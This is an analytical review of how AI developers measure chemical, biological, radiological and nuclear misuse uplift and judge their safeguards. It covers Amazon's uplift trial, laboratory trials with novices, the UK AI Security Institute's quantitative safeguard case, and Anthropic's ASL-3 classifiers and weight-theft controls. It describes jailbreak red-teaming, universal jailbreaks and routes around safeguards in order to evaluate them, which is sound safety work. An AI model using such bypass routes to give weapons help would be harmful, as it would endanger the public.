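The paper has several inconsistencies, most of them minor:

- The group sizes add up to 531, but the stated total is 527.
- There are 46 technical and 32 operational specialists, which makes 78, but the stated total is 67. The figures agree if the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts are the same people, and the paper says these two groups "largely coincided".
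- A note under the main results gives 70% as the cut-off for reliability. No domain would come close to passing on that basis. The text assigns the 70% to interactive instruction and takes the reliability cut-offs from past plots, so the note is almost certainly a mistake.

A more serious problem is that the results table may be wrong to mark radiological as having met the decision rule, which requires gains in both creating and revising plans. The text describes significant generative uplift in that domain but never mentions a matching gain from revision. The recommendations likewise include the question of why the model provided "generative uplift". Technical specialists gave radiological plans written with the model an average 28% chance of delivery, against 17% for plans that group A had revised with it. According to the text, the two comparisons also produced significant changes in opposite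 directions in at least one domain, which it does not name.

### Could the rule miss real uplift?

The rule could miss a real danger because creating a plan and revising one are different tasks. A model might be excellent at creating plans and mediocre at revising them, and an attacker who started with the model would get the full benefit. Gupta and colleagues themselves observe that measuring one kind of uplift would give an incomplete picture. Yet under their rule, a large gain in one task does not count without a gain in the other. The chemical domain may be an example, since the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but the domain did not meet the rule.

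The researchers defend the requirement as protection against statistical noise. It also compensates for the missing fourth group. Group A may have improved only because it had more time, but under this rule extra time alone cannot produce a finding of uplift.

These are good reasons for caution before announcing that a model provides uplift. But a safety case has to support the claim that it doesn't, and there the same caution makes it easier for the model to pass. The Bonferroni correction also makes passing easier. In the chemical domain, with 45 people in group C and 92 in the comparison group, a rough calculation suggests that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations, if the correction covered 29 scores. If the standard deviation was 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, that gain would be about 1.4 points. The study counts a gain of 1 point as material,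 so it could then quite easily miss material gains.

A better rule for a safety case would require the largest uplift consistent with the data to be under 10% of the scale. Either kind of uplift could trigger further testing. This would produce more false alarms and require more participants, but a false alarm before release does much less harm than a missed weapon risk.

### Mitigation, retesting and release

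After finding radiological uplift, Amazon added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated its content moderation. Gupta and colleagues report that a retest with the same framework confirmed that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but they give no scores or group sizes for it. This is a significant gap because the detailed results are for an earlier version, so the retest is the evidence for the model people would use.

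The retest also changes the kind of safety argument. Amazon first tested whether the model provided material uplift, which would support an inability argument. For radiological weapons, it now relies on trained refusals and filters, so the argument depends on how well they withstand a determined user. The original study may have depended partly on safeguards too. Krishna and colleagues write that the chemical, biological and nuclear results confirmed that the existing safety systems were effective. The results could confirm this only if those systems were running during the test, in which case they do not show how much the model could help someone who got around them.

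Outside experts at Nemesys found a problem that Amazon then tried to fix. The chemistry and biology tests that Krishna and colleagues report could not have revealed it, because none of them covered radiological weapons. Krishna and colleagues call Nemesys an independent auditor, but its staff wrote the 2026 paper jointly with Amazon's, which makes it less independent than an auditor that reports separately.

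According to the summary for Nova 2.0 Lite, the model remained "below the overall CBRN threshold". If this was the same study, it is hard to see how, because the radiological domain met every criterion and neither paper explains how the four domains combine into an overall result. Failing to help with three kinds of weapon does not make a model's help with the fourth less dangerous.

### From written plans to laboratory work

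Earlier trials of planning were much smaller. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a red-team study for the research organisation RAND. According to Gupta and colleagues, the study randomly assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from around summer 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). RAND said this showed that existing models did not measurably change the risk.

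With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and one unusually capable person could have shifted the result. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat the result as conclusive, and that it was mainly useful for improving future studies.

Another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about models from 2024. It documents conversations in which three models gave accurate instructions, and it disputes how much attackers depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. But the conversations had no comparison group, so they cannot establish uplift, just as expert-level ratings could not in Amazon's chemical domain.

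Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Neither the investigators nor the people assessing the results knew who was in which group. The models' safety classifiers were off, so answers blocked by them cannot explain the outcome.

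Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the study found no sign of uplift (p = 0.759). However, Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

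The researchers therefore pooled the data from all the tasks after the trial and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. The most reasonable interpretation is that the model gives a modest benefit of uncertain size, probably less than a tripling. A safety case also needs an upper limit like this, which Amazon's pass-or-fail rule does not provide.

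The trial's results suggest some reasons why the models did not help more. On one task, the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Doing well on computer-based tasks is also apparently quite different from doing well in the lab. In another trial that Gupta and colleagues list, novices answered computer-based biology tasks about four times as accurately with a model.

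The Amazon study and the laboratory trial agree fairly well on biology, since neither found a clear benefit on its main measure. The trial is weaker evidence about the radiological finding, because a radiological attack requires different skills. The trial's results will also become outdated, because its models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

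The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices spent five hours planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The study cannot support that conclusion because all participants relied entirely on their assigned model. Without a group that used only public tools, it could at most show whether one model helped more than the other.

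### Where the threshold should lie

Even a perfect trial would not determine how much uplift is acceptable. Amazon's threshold of 10% of the scale is a convention, and nobody knows how many more attacks would succeed if plans scored one point higher.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a common numerical minimum for AI companies, but concluded that the evidence was too limited to set one for biological weapons. An attack has several stages, and its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage. Models help mostly with the stages that depend on information, rather than those that depend on materials and practical skill.

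Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting the planning right, a 10% chance of obtaining materials, a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 50% chance at delivery. The attack then succeeds 0.25% of the time. If a model makes the planning perfect, this rises to 0.5%. One could call the change small because the attack still nearly always fails, or large because the risk has doubled. Whoever sets a threshold has to decide whether the absolute or the relative change matters.

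The physical stages may also be less of an obstacle than they seem. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker may have several ways to obtain materials and needs only one to work. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of obtaining materials is about 27%, and the whole chain succeeds about 1.4% of the time when planning is perfect.

The companies' thresholds for lower-skilled attackers use similar language but are hard to apply. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI asks about "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Google DeepMind refers to uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm at severe scale. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model crosses its threshold. As a precaution, Anthropic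 and OpenAI have both treated models as having crossed their thresholds without definitive evidence. This is a sensible response to a vague threshold, and in one respect it is stricter than Amazon's approach, which requires proof of uplift on several tests at once.

Amazon's threshold is broader in another respect, because the wording that Anterola and colleagues quote from Anthropic and OpenAI covers only chemical and biological weapons. A radiological result like Amazon's would not cross either company's threshold, however large the uplift.

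## The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of misuse risk under safeguards

Since Amazon published no scores for its retest, outsiders cannot tell how much risk remained after its refusals and filters. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, has proposed a method for estimating such risk numerically, which it outlines in a web post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the full argument. Clymer also led the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into four kinds.

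The safety case concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could meaningfully help cause some large-scale harm. This rules out an inability argument, so the developer claims that the assistant with safeguards adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. The developer can measure harm in deaths or money, but it has to set the threshold beforehand by translating the risk levels in its own safety framework into numbers.

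The argument covers only novices, meaning people who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

### Measuring the effort

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests, which should cover each stage of the route to harm in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards, which might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. Some requests may be too dangerous to show even to testers. The developer can substitute milder ones if it can show they are a fair substitute, for instance because it trained the safeguards to refuse both just as thoroughly.

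A red team then tries to get the requests answered despite trained refusals, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays for jailbreak reports and updates its models daily to block any jailbreaks it learns about. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model would have been). For each tester, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards.

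Account bans are awkward to test because testers who lost their accounts would be locked out for much of the study. Testers in the main test therefore keep their accounts, but they are told when they would have lost one, and time is added to their score. A second red team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for methods that would be illegal to try.

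An unmotivated red team would make weak safeguards look strong. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for the risk they expose, and pay members of the public only for requests they get answered. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer. The institute's earlier guidance, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, likewise recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess it. The case is hypothetical, so outside experts did not change any real release, but under this design they would make the measurement that the developer's claim about its safeguards depends on.

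### Turning effort into yearly risk

Safeguards cost attackers time, and some attackers will give up before they succeed. To estimate how many, the developer needs these inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from each success
- *f(t)*, the distribution of how long attackers keep trying
- *p*<sub>none</sub>*(t)*, the chance of success after time *t* without the assistant
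- *p*<sub>pre</sub>*(t)*, the same chance with the unprotected assistant
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day to the unprotected assistant
- *E(r)*, the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards

Only the last comes from the red team. Threat specialists estimate the rest, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities for *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *Q*. The yearly risk is then:

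*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p(t)* *f(t)* d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates *R* once with *p*<sub>none</sub> and once with *p*<sub>post</sub>, the chance of success with the protected assistant. The difference between the two is the uplift, which the developer compares with its threshold:

*U* = *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>

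(The published equation for *R*<sub>none</sub> contains *p*<sub>pre</sub>. This must be a misprint, because the uplift could then never be greater than zero.)

The red team's results enter through *p*<sub>post</sub>:

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E(r)*) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

With safeguards, an attacker reaches the same chance of success as without them, but later. Suppose a novice makes 5 requests a day and needs 100 answers, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If the safeguards add 40 days, the novice has to work until day 60 to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had on day 20. Anyone who gives up sooner never reaches it. An attacker with unlimited patience would eventually do as well as without safeguards.

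### An example with invented numbers

Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year, each with an average success chance of 0.01% without the assistant and 0.03% with the unprotected assistant. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, an increase of 0.2, or one extra success every five years on average.

Now suppose safeguards deter nine in ten of these attackers from using the assistant, and those attackers return to other tools. The expected number of successes a year is 900 × 0.01% + 100 × 0.03% = 0.12. The assistant adds 0.02 successes a year, or one every fifty years. If each success kills 10,000 people, the safeguards reduce the added harm from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 200. With a threshold of 500, the developer could release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one.

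The result depends on what the deterred attackers do next. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests as they would to an unprotected assistant, in the same order, however long it takes. Taken literally, this means that 900 people keep struggling with the safeguards and have almost no chance of success, although they would have done better with a search engine. The total would then be about 0.03 successes, compared with 0.1 if the developer had released nothing, and the developer could conclude that its product prevents attacks. The estimate should instead use the higher of each attacker's chances with and without the assistant, because otherwise the time most attackers waste can offset the help a few receive.

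The developer can also work backwards from the threshold. In this example, safeguards would have to deter at least three-quarters of attempts to keep the added deaths at or below 500. Anterola and colleagues did a similar calculation for cyberattacks, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm. On their central guesses, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service offers to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. They treat this as a target for auditors to check and do not claim that any existing safeguards meet it.

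### Which guess matters most

The table changes one input of the invented example at a time.

| Change | Extra successes a year | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 200 |
| Attempts double to 2,000 | 0.04 | 400 |
| Deaths per success double to 20,000 | 0.02 | 400 |
| Safeguards deter eight in ten instead of nine | 0.04 | 400 |
| Success chance with the unprotected assistant doubles to 0.06% | 0.05 | 500 |
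| Success chance without the assistant doubles to 0.02% | 0.01 | 100 |

Doubling the chance of success with the assistant has the largest effect, because the uplift depends on the gap between the chances of success with and without it. But no row is much worse than the others. Since the inputs mostly multiply together, the most important guess is the one that could be furthest from the truth.

The number of attempts is probably the least certain input. A red team can measure the effect of safeguards, and trials can measure the chance of success, at least roughly. But nobody can count the people who secretly try to build a weapon and fail, so an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With 10,000 attempts a year, the protected assistant would add 2,000 expected deaths, four times the threshold.

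A single best guess can also hide this danger. Suppose 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts are equally likely. The average is 3,700, which gives 740 extra deaths, so the developer should not release the assistant, even though the middle value gives only 200. Strictly, *a* is the average, but an expert asked for one number may well name the middle one.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore ask experts to give a range for each input. They then run Monte Carlo simulations, which draw many random combinations of values from those ranges to produce a range of possible harm. They estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes.

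Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, which provides some check on the guesses. If nobody had succeeded in 20 years, for example, a true rate above about 0.15 successful attacks a year would be hard to believe, and the invented baseline of 0.1 would only just be plausible. However, the lack of attacks limits only the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. It cannot be used to work out how much a new assistant will change either one.

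Most published estimates rely on expert judgment. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The participants estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. That higher estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models' parameters private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

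Those measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk, much like the safeguards in the invented example. But an AI company does not control the screening of genetic orders, so it could not attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards. The experts also underestimated AI progress. Most participants expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, yet OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

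Similar totals can also come from quite different guesses. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a scenario in which AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Its web summary gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. If both totals refer to the increase, the report implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and the summary about 2 million.

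Even a precise trial result would not translate directly into an estimate of risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. In the institute's formula, multiplying the chance of success by five would multiply the risk from novices by five. The estimates may differ because the forecasters considered obstacles outside the laboratory, or attackers who are not novices.

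### Keeping the estimate valid after release

New jailbreaks can make a red team's estimate outdated soon after release. The people who find them need not be attackers themselves, since anyone can post a method online. Clymer and colleagues propose three policies to deal with this:

1. Before release, the developer tests the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
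2. After release, the red team keeps testing, sometimes for months at a time, and can use whatever a real novice could find or buy.
3. If the forecast risk is heading above the threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards within a month or, failing that, restricts access.

For the second policy, a developer can run a bounty programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre think the programmes launched by OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful for this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

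The one-month limit is arbitrary, but Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, suddenly defeats the safeguards. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because attackers need time to finish. A developer that acts within one month therefore has some time to spare.

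The invented example shows roughly how much the third policy helps. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a jailbreak that removes all protection. If the jailbreak lasted a full year, the expected number of extra successes would rise from 0.02 to 0.038 a year. If the developer fixed it after a month, the number would rise to only about 0.022, ignoring any help from that month that attackers could still use afterwards.

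This reasoning does not work for fast attacks. If a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days, a month would be much too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also assume in their simulation that a jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, although a widely publicised one could prompt more people to try.

The paper also gives two starting points for the one-month deadline. In its summary, the month begins when the developer sees the risk rising towards the threshold. In the full argument, it begins when the developer identifies risk already above the threshold, which would allow up to a month of unacceptable risk. The first version is better, but it requires the developer to forecast risk a month ahead.

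The main evidence that the developer will act in time is its policy, which is only a promise and could be expensive to keep. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release. A reviewer could reasonably ask for the results of that rehearsal and the name of the person with the authority to restrict access.

### Do the assumptions make the estimate cautious?

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This works for some assumptions. For example, testers can choose the easiest requests in any order, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times.

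The fixed rate of requests is conservative only if the developer sets it high enough. In the example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. The test therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, while the public service updates them only every 24 hours. If an attacker could use 50 answers a day, perhaps because software was handling much of the work, the test would fix gaps in the safeguards faster than the public service would, and the safeguards would look stronger than they are.

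Assuming that attempts are independent does not affect the estimate much, because the expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success, even if the attempts influence one another. But a shared jailbreak could help hundreds of people at once, so there might be many quiet years and then several attacks close together. This pattern can have the same expected harm as a steady risk and so meet the same threshold, though hospitals and governments would probably find the cluster harder to handle.

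The least cautious assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. The formula uses the same *a* with and without the assistant, so it leaves out anyone who tries only because the assistant exists. Suppose releasing the assistant raises attempts from 1,000 to 1,500 a year, and safeguards still deter nine in ten from using it. The expected number of successes is then 0.18 a year, compared with 0.1 without the release. The extra harm is 800 deaths a year, which is four times the original estimate and well above the threshold.

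Other researchers let this number vary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine cyberattack models that include AI's effect on the number of attackers and how often they attack. Anterola and colleagues warn that if AI systems attack autonomously, the number of attacks may depend more on what the systems can do than on how many people want to attack. They also caution that a conservative value for one input does not make the whole estimate conservative.

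The red team is another weak point. Its members are supposed to be more skilled on average than individual novices, which is easy to arrange. But the danger comes mostly from the luckiest or most skilled outsiders, any of whom can share a method with everyone else. Letting the red team search for published methods helps, although it can find them only after someone has posted them.

Like Amazon's study, the estimate leaves out expert attackers. It also leaves out anyone who could succeed in under two weeks. Making every other assumption more pessimistic would not account for either group. Clymer and colleagues also worry that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

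At four points in the written safety case, the only evidence listed is "Expert assessment". One of these assessments supports all the threat specialists' inputs, including the number of attackers. The developer would presumably choose the experts, and it benefits from a low estimate of that number. The institute's guidance recommends sharing the justification with third parties for criticism and perhaps publishing a redacted version. If that version included the inputs, an outsider who thought the developer had counted too few attackers could raise *a* and see whether the assistant stayed below the threshold.

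## Anthropic's releases under stronger biological safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. The company applied them because it had not ruled out that the model could help someone build a weapon, which was sufficient reason under its own policy even though it had not shown that the model could.

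Anthropic published its reasons for thinking the protections were adequate, and this account is fairly close to a safety case. Unlike the UK institute's example, it concerns a real product, so readers can compare later events with what the company expected.

### Why "cannot rule out" was enough

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force set a capability threshold called CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic could release a model with ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic explained at the launch that the stronger protections applied to any model it had not yet shown to be that far below the threshold.

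Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why Opus 4 failed this test, when the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold to pass. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic was still determining whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and kept the option of returning to ordinary protections if the model had not.

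This reverses the burden of proof in Amazon's study, where a model counted as safe unless several tests together showed uplift. In an invented example, a trial puts a model's uplift between −2% and 14% of the scale, and the threshold is 10%. Under Amazon's rule, the trial does not show uplift because the true value could be zero. Under Anthropic's rule, the model needs stronger protections because the true value could be 14%. A small or badly run trial therefore helps the developer under Amazon's rule but hurts it under Anthropic's.

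The reversal applies only to the decision to add safeguards. Anthropic allowed itself more leeway in judging whether those safeguards are good enough.

### What the safeguards had to achieve

The ASL-3 standard calls for measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as requiring the company to find the most likely routes by which AI could help someone get and use a CBRN weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. "Significant" is as hard to apply as "sufficiently" in the York diagram, and Anthropic acknowledges that others could read the standard more strictly. Anthropic also declines to give a numerical risk estimate comparable to the UK institute's expected deaths per year, because it says no solid real-world statistics exist.

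The argument depends on a picture of the attacker. Anthropic consulted the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of other experts, and concluded that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would want a universal jailbreak that does not make the answers much worse. When the company first wrote the standard, these were easy to find for most models. The safeguards aim to make them rare and short-lived:

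- Constitutional Classifiers read what goes into the model and what comes out, and block harmful material in real time. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly permissible. A language model generates examples of each, and the company trains the classifiers on them.
- Slower, more powerful classifiers look through traffic afterwards for jailbreaks that got past the first ones.
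- A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak.
- Threat-intelligence firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.
- When a jailbreak turns up, staff retrain the classifiers on many machine-written variations of it.
- Customers with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption from the classifiers, after manual vetting.

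### The test figures

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Public challenge, eight questions | Of 339 people who got past the first question, 4 answered all eight, after an average of about 50 hours |
| Earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours |
| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 biology questions | 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts blocked |
| Attacks collected through a bug bounty | 98.3% blocked, against 93.1% for the previous system |
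| Retraining after new jailbreaks | Attack success down from 11% to 0.53% |

The first two results are the most useful because people were free to invent new attacks, but they concern earlier classifiers. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed might be less robust, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests. The public challenge also used questions about chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers on Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in the activation report.

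That footnote narrows the whole argument. The threshold concerns all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but for three of them the model still relied mainly on its trained refusals, which jailbreaks can defeat. Amazon's radiological finding suggests that this gap mattered. (Anthropic later built a separate classifier for nuclear topics with the US nuclear security agency.)

The percentages in the middle of the table are less informative than they look because they measure resistance to attacks that people had already devised, some of them against an older version, and real attackers would adapt. A block rate also doesn't translate directly into the hours of effort that the UK institute's method requires, since someone whose first attempt fails can try again.

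Anthropic also argues that successful jailbreaks make answers worse. It compares answers from the public challenge with those of a "helpful-only" model, a version without trained refusals. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 69% as high for detail as the helpful-only model's. Anthropic describes the helpful-only model's score as consistently much higher, but on one question the jailbroken answers scored better, at 4.8 against 4.4. More importantly, as Anthropic points out, participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. The comparison therefore mostly shows where participants stopped, while a real attacker would have good reason to continue.

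The evidence for retraining is stronger. The researchers split about 16,000 earlier red-teaming prompts by date, trained on variations of the first half and tested on the second, so the test at least used newer attacks than the training did. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, so repairs also hinder legitimate researchers.

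### How often a jailbreak would be available

On this basis, Anthropic predicts that highly effective public jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is the closest thing in the argument to a measure of remaining risk, but the company does not show how it arrived at the figure.

An attacker who has access only one day in five still has it about 73 days a year, so the interruptions are less reassuring than they first appear. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. That takes 20 days with constant access and 100 days with access one day in five, which is slow but possible for someone patient enough to save up questions. The interruptions help most if the attacker needs an answer on the day an experiment goes wrong, or gives up when access disappears. Both seem plausible, but Anthropic did not test either.

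Anthropic considers six other routes and judges all of them unlikely. An attacker might find a private jailbreak, buy one, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the model, use a copy that someone else stole, or piece together an answer from innocent-looking questions. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little help or who choose a weapon it has not focused on. The argument works only if the list of routes is complete, as with the hazards in the York diagram. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its list was incomplete.

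### The separate argument about theft

Someone who stole the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, could avoid all of these safeguards by running the model on other computers, with no classifiers, no monitoring and no account to ban. ASL-3 therefore has a separate security standard, with its own argument.

The standard covers theft by activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, as well as theft through untargeted state hacking. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, whom the policy defines as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The claim therefore doesn't cover the employees best placed to take the model, although some of the controls would still hinder them.

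Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company devices run only approved software. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. In a hypothetical example, copying a one-terabyte model at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take nearly four months, giving the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic described this control as preliminary and expected to reach low enough limits only "over time".

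Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, and penetration testers simulate attacks. In its public argument about theft, Anthropic describes the controls and reports that 5.2% of staff worked on security, just above the standard's 5% minimum. But it gives no result comparable to the 50 hours in the jailbreak challenge, such as how long a skilled intruder took to make any progress.

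### From a pause pledge to Risk Reports

At the time of Opus 4, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which could have required it to stop training or deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has a different structure, with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular Risk Reports and an appendix on competitors. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

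The reasoning behind that condition is that if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause removes little of the danger and lets developers who may be less careful take the lead. But every leading company can make the same argument about the others. And if somebody else would have created the risk anyway, that is a reason to think stopping is futile, but it isn't evidence that the system is safe.

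The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also says the new policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility, so he pays less attention to its exact wording than he once did. Later revisions give him some support, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. A company that learns quickly should revise its policy, but outsiders can hardly hold a release to a standard that may have changed since the previous release.

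Unlike a system card, which covers one new model, a Risk Report covers all of the company's models. It also explains how the models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards combine into an overall level of risk, which supplies much of the argument that a system card leaves out.

Outside review can make such a report more accurate. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of the first Risk Report, from February. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR did not review the weapons chapters.

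### CB-1 and CB-2

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, defines them as follows:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and deploy it.
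- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing one, so that a well-resourced team could do without them.

The CB-1 threshold is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold but excludes radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, without claiming certainty. The model scored 0.56 on a virology test with images, against an expert average of 0.221. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long design tasks, for which the company considers any score above 0.80 notable. The ASL-3 protections therefore apply, and this part of the argument has changed little since Opus 4.

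It was much harder to decide whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2. The strongest evidence that it had came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each was paired with an expert in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Independent graders guessed that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

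Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been. If all six teams had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Graders also estimated the time saved without a measured comparison.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. On unpublished tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, Mythos 5 matched or exceeded strong human performers at predicting how genetic sequences behave. Red-teamers from Deloitte found it more capable than its predecessor, and several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. Testers mostly used a version without trained refusals, so these results may reflect the model's underlying ability better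 than Amazon's did.

However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It accepted flawed plans even after identifying the flaws, and it underestimated how long tasks would take. Five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had a critical gap. Anthropic could not test any of the model's designs in a laboratory.

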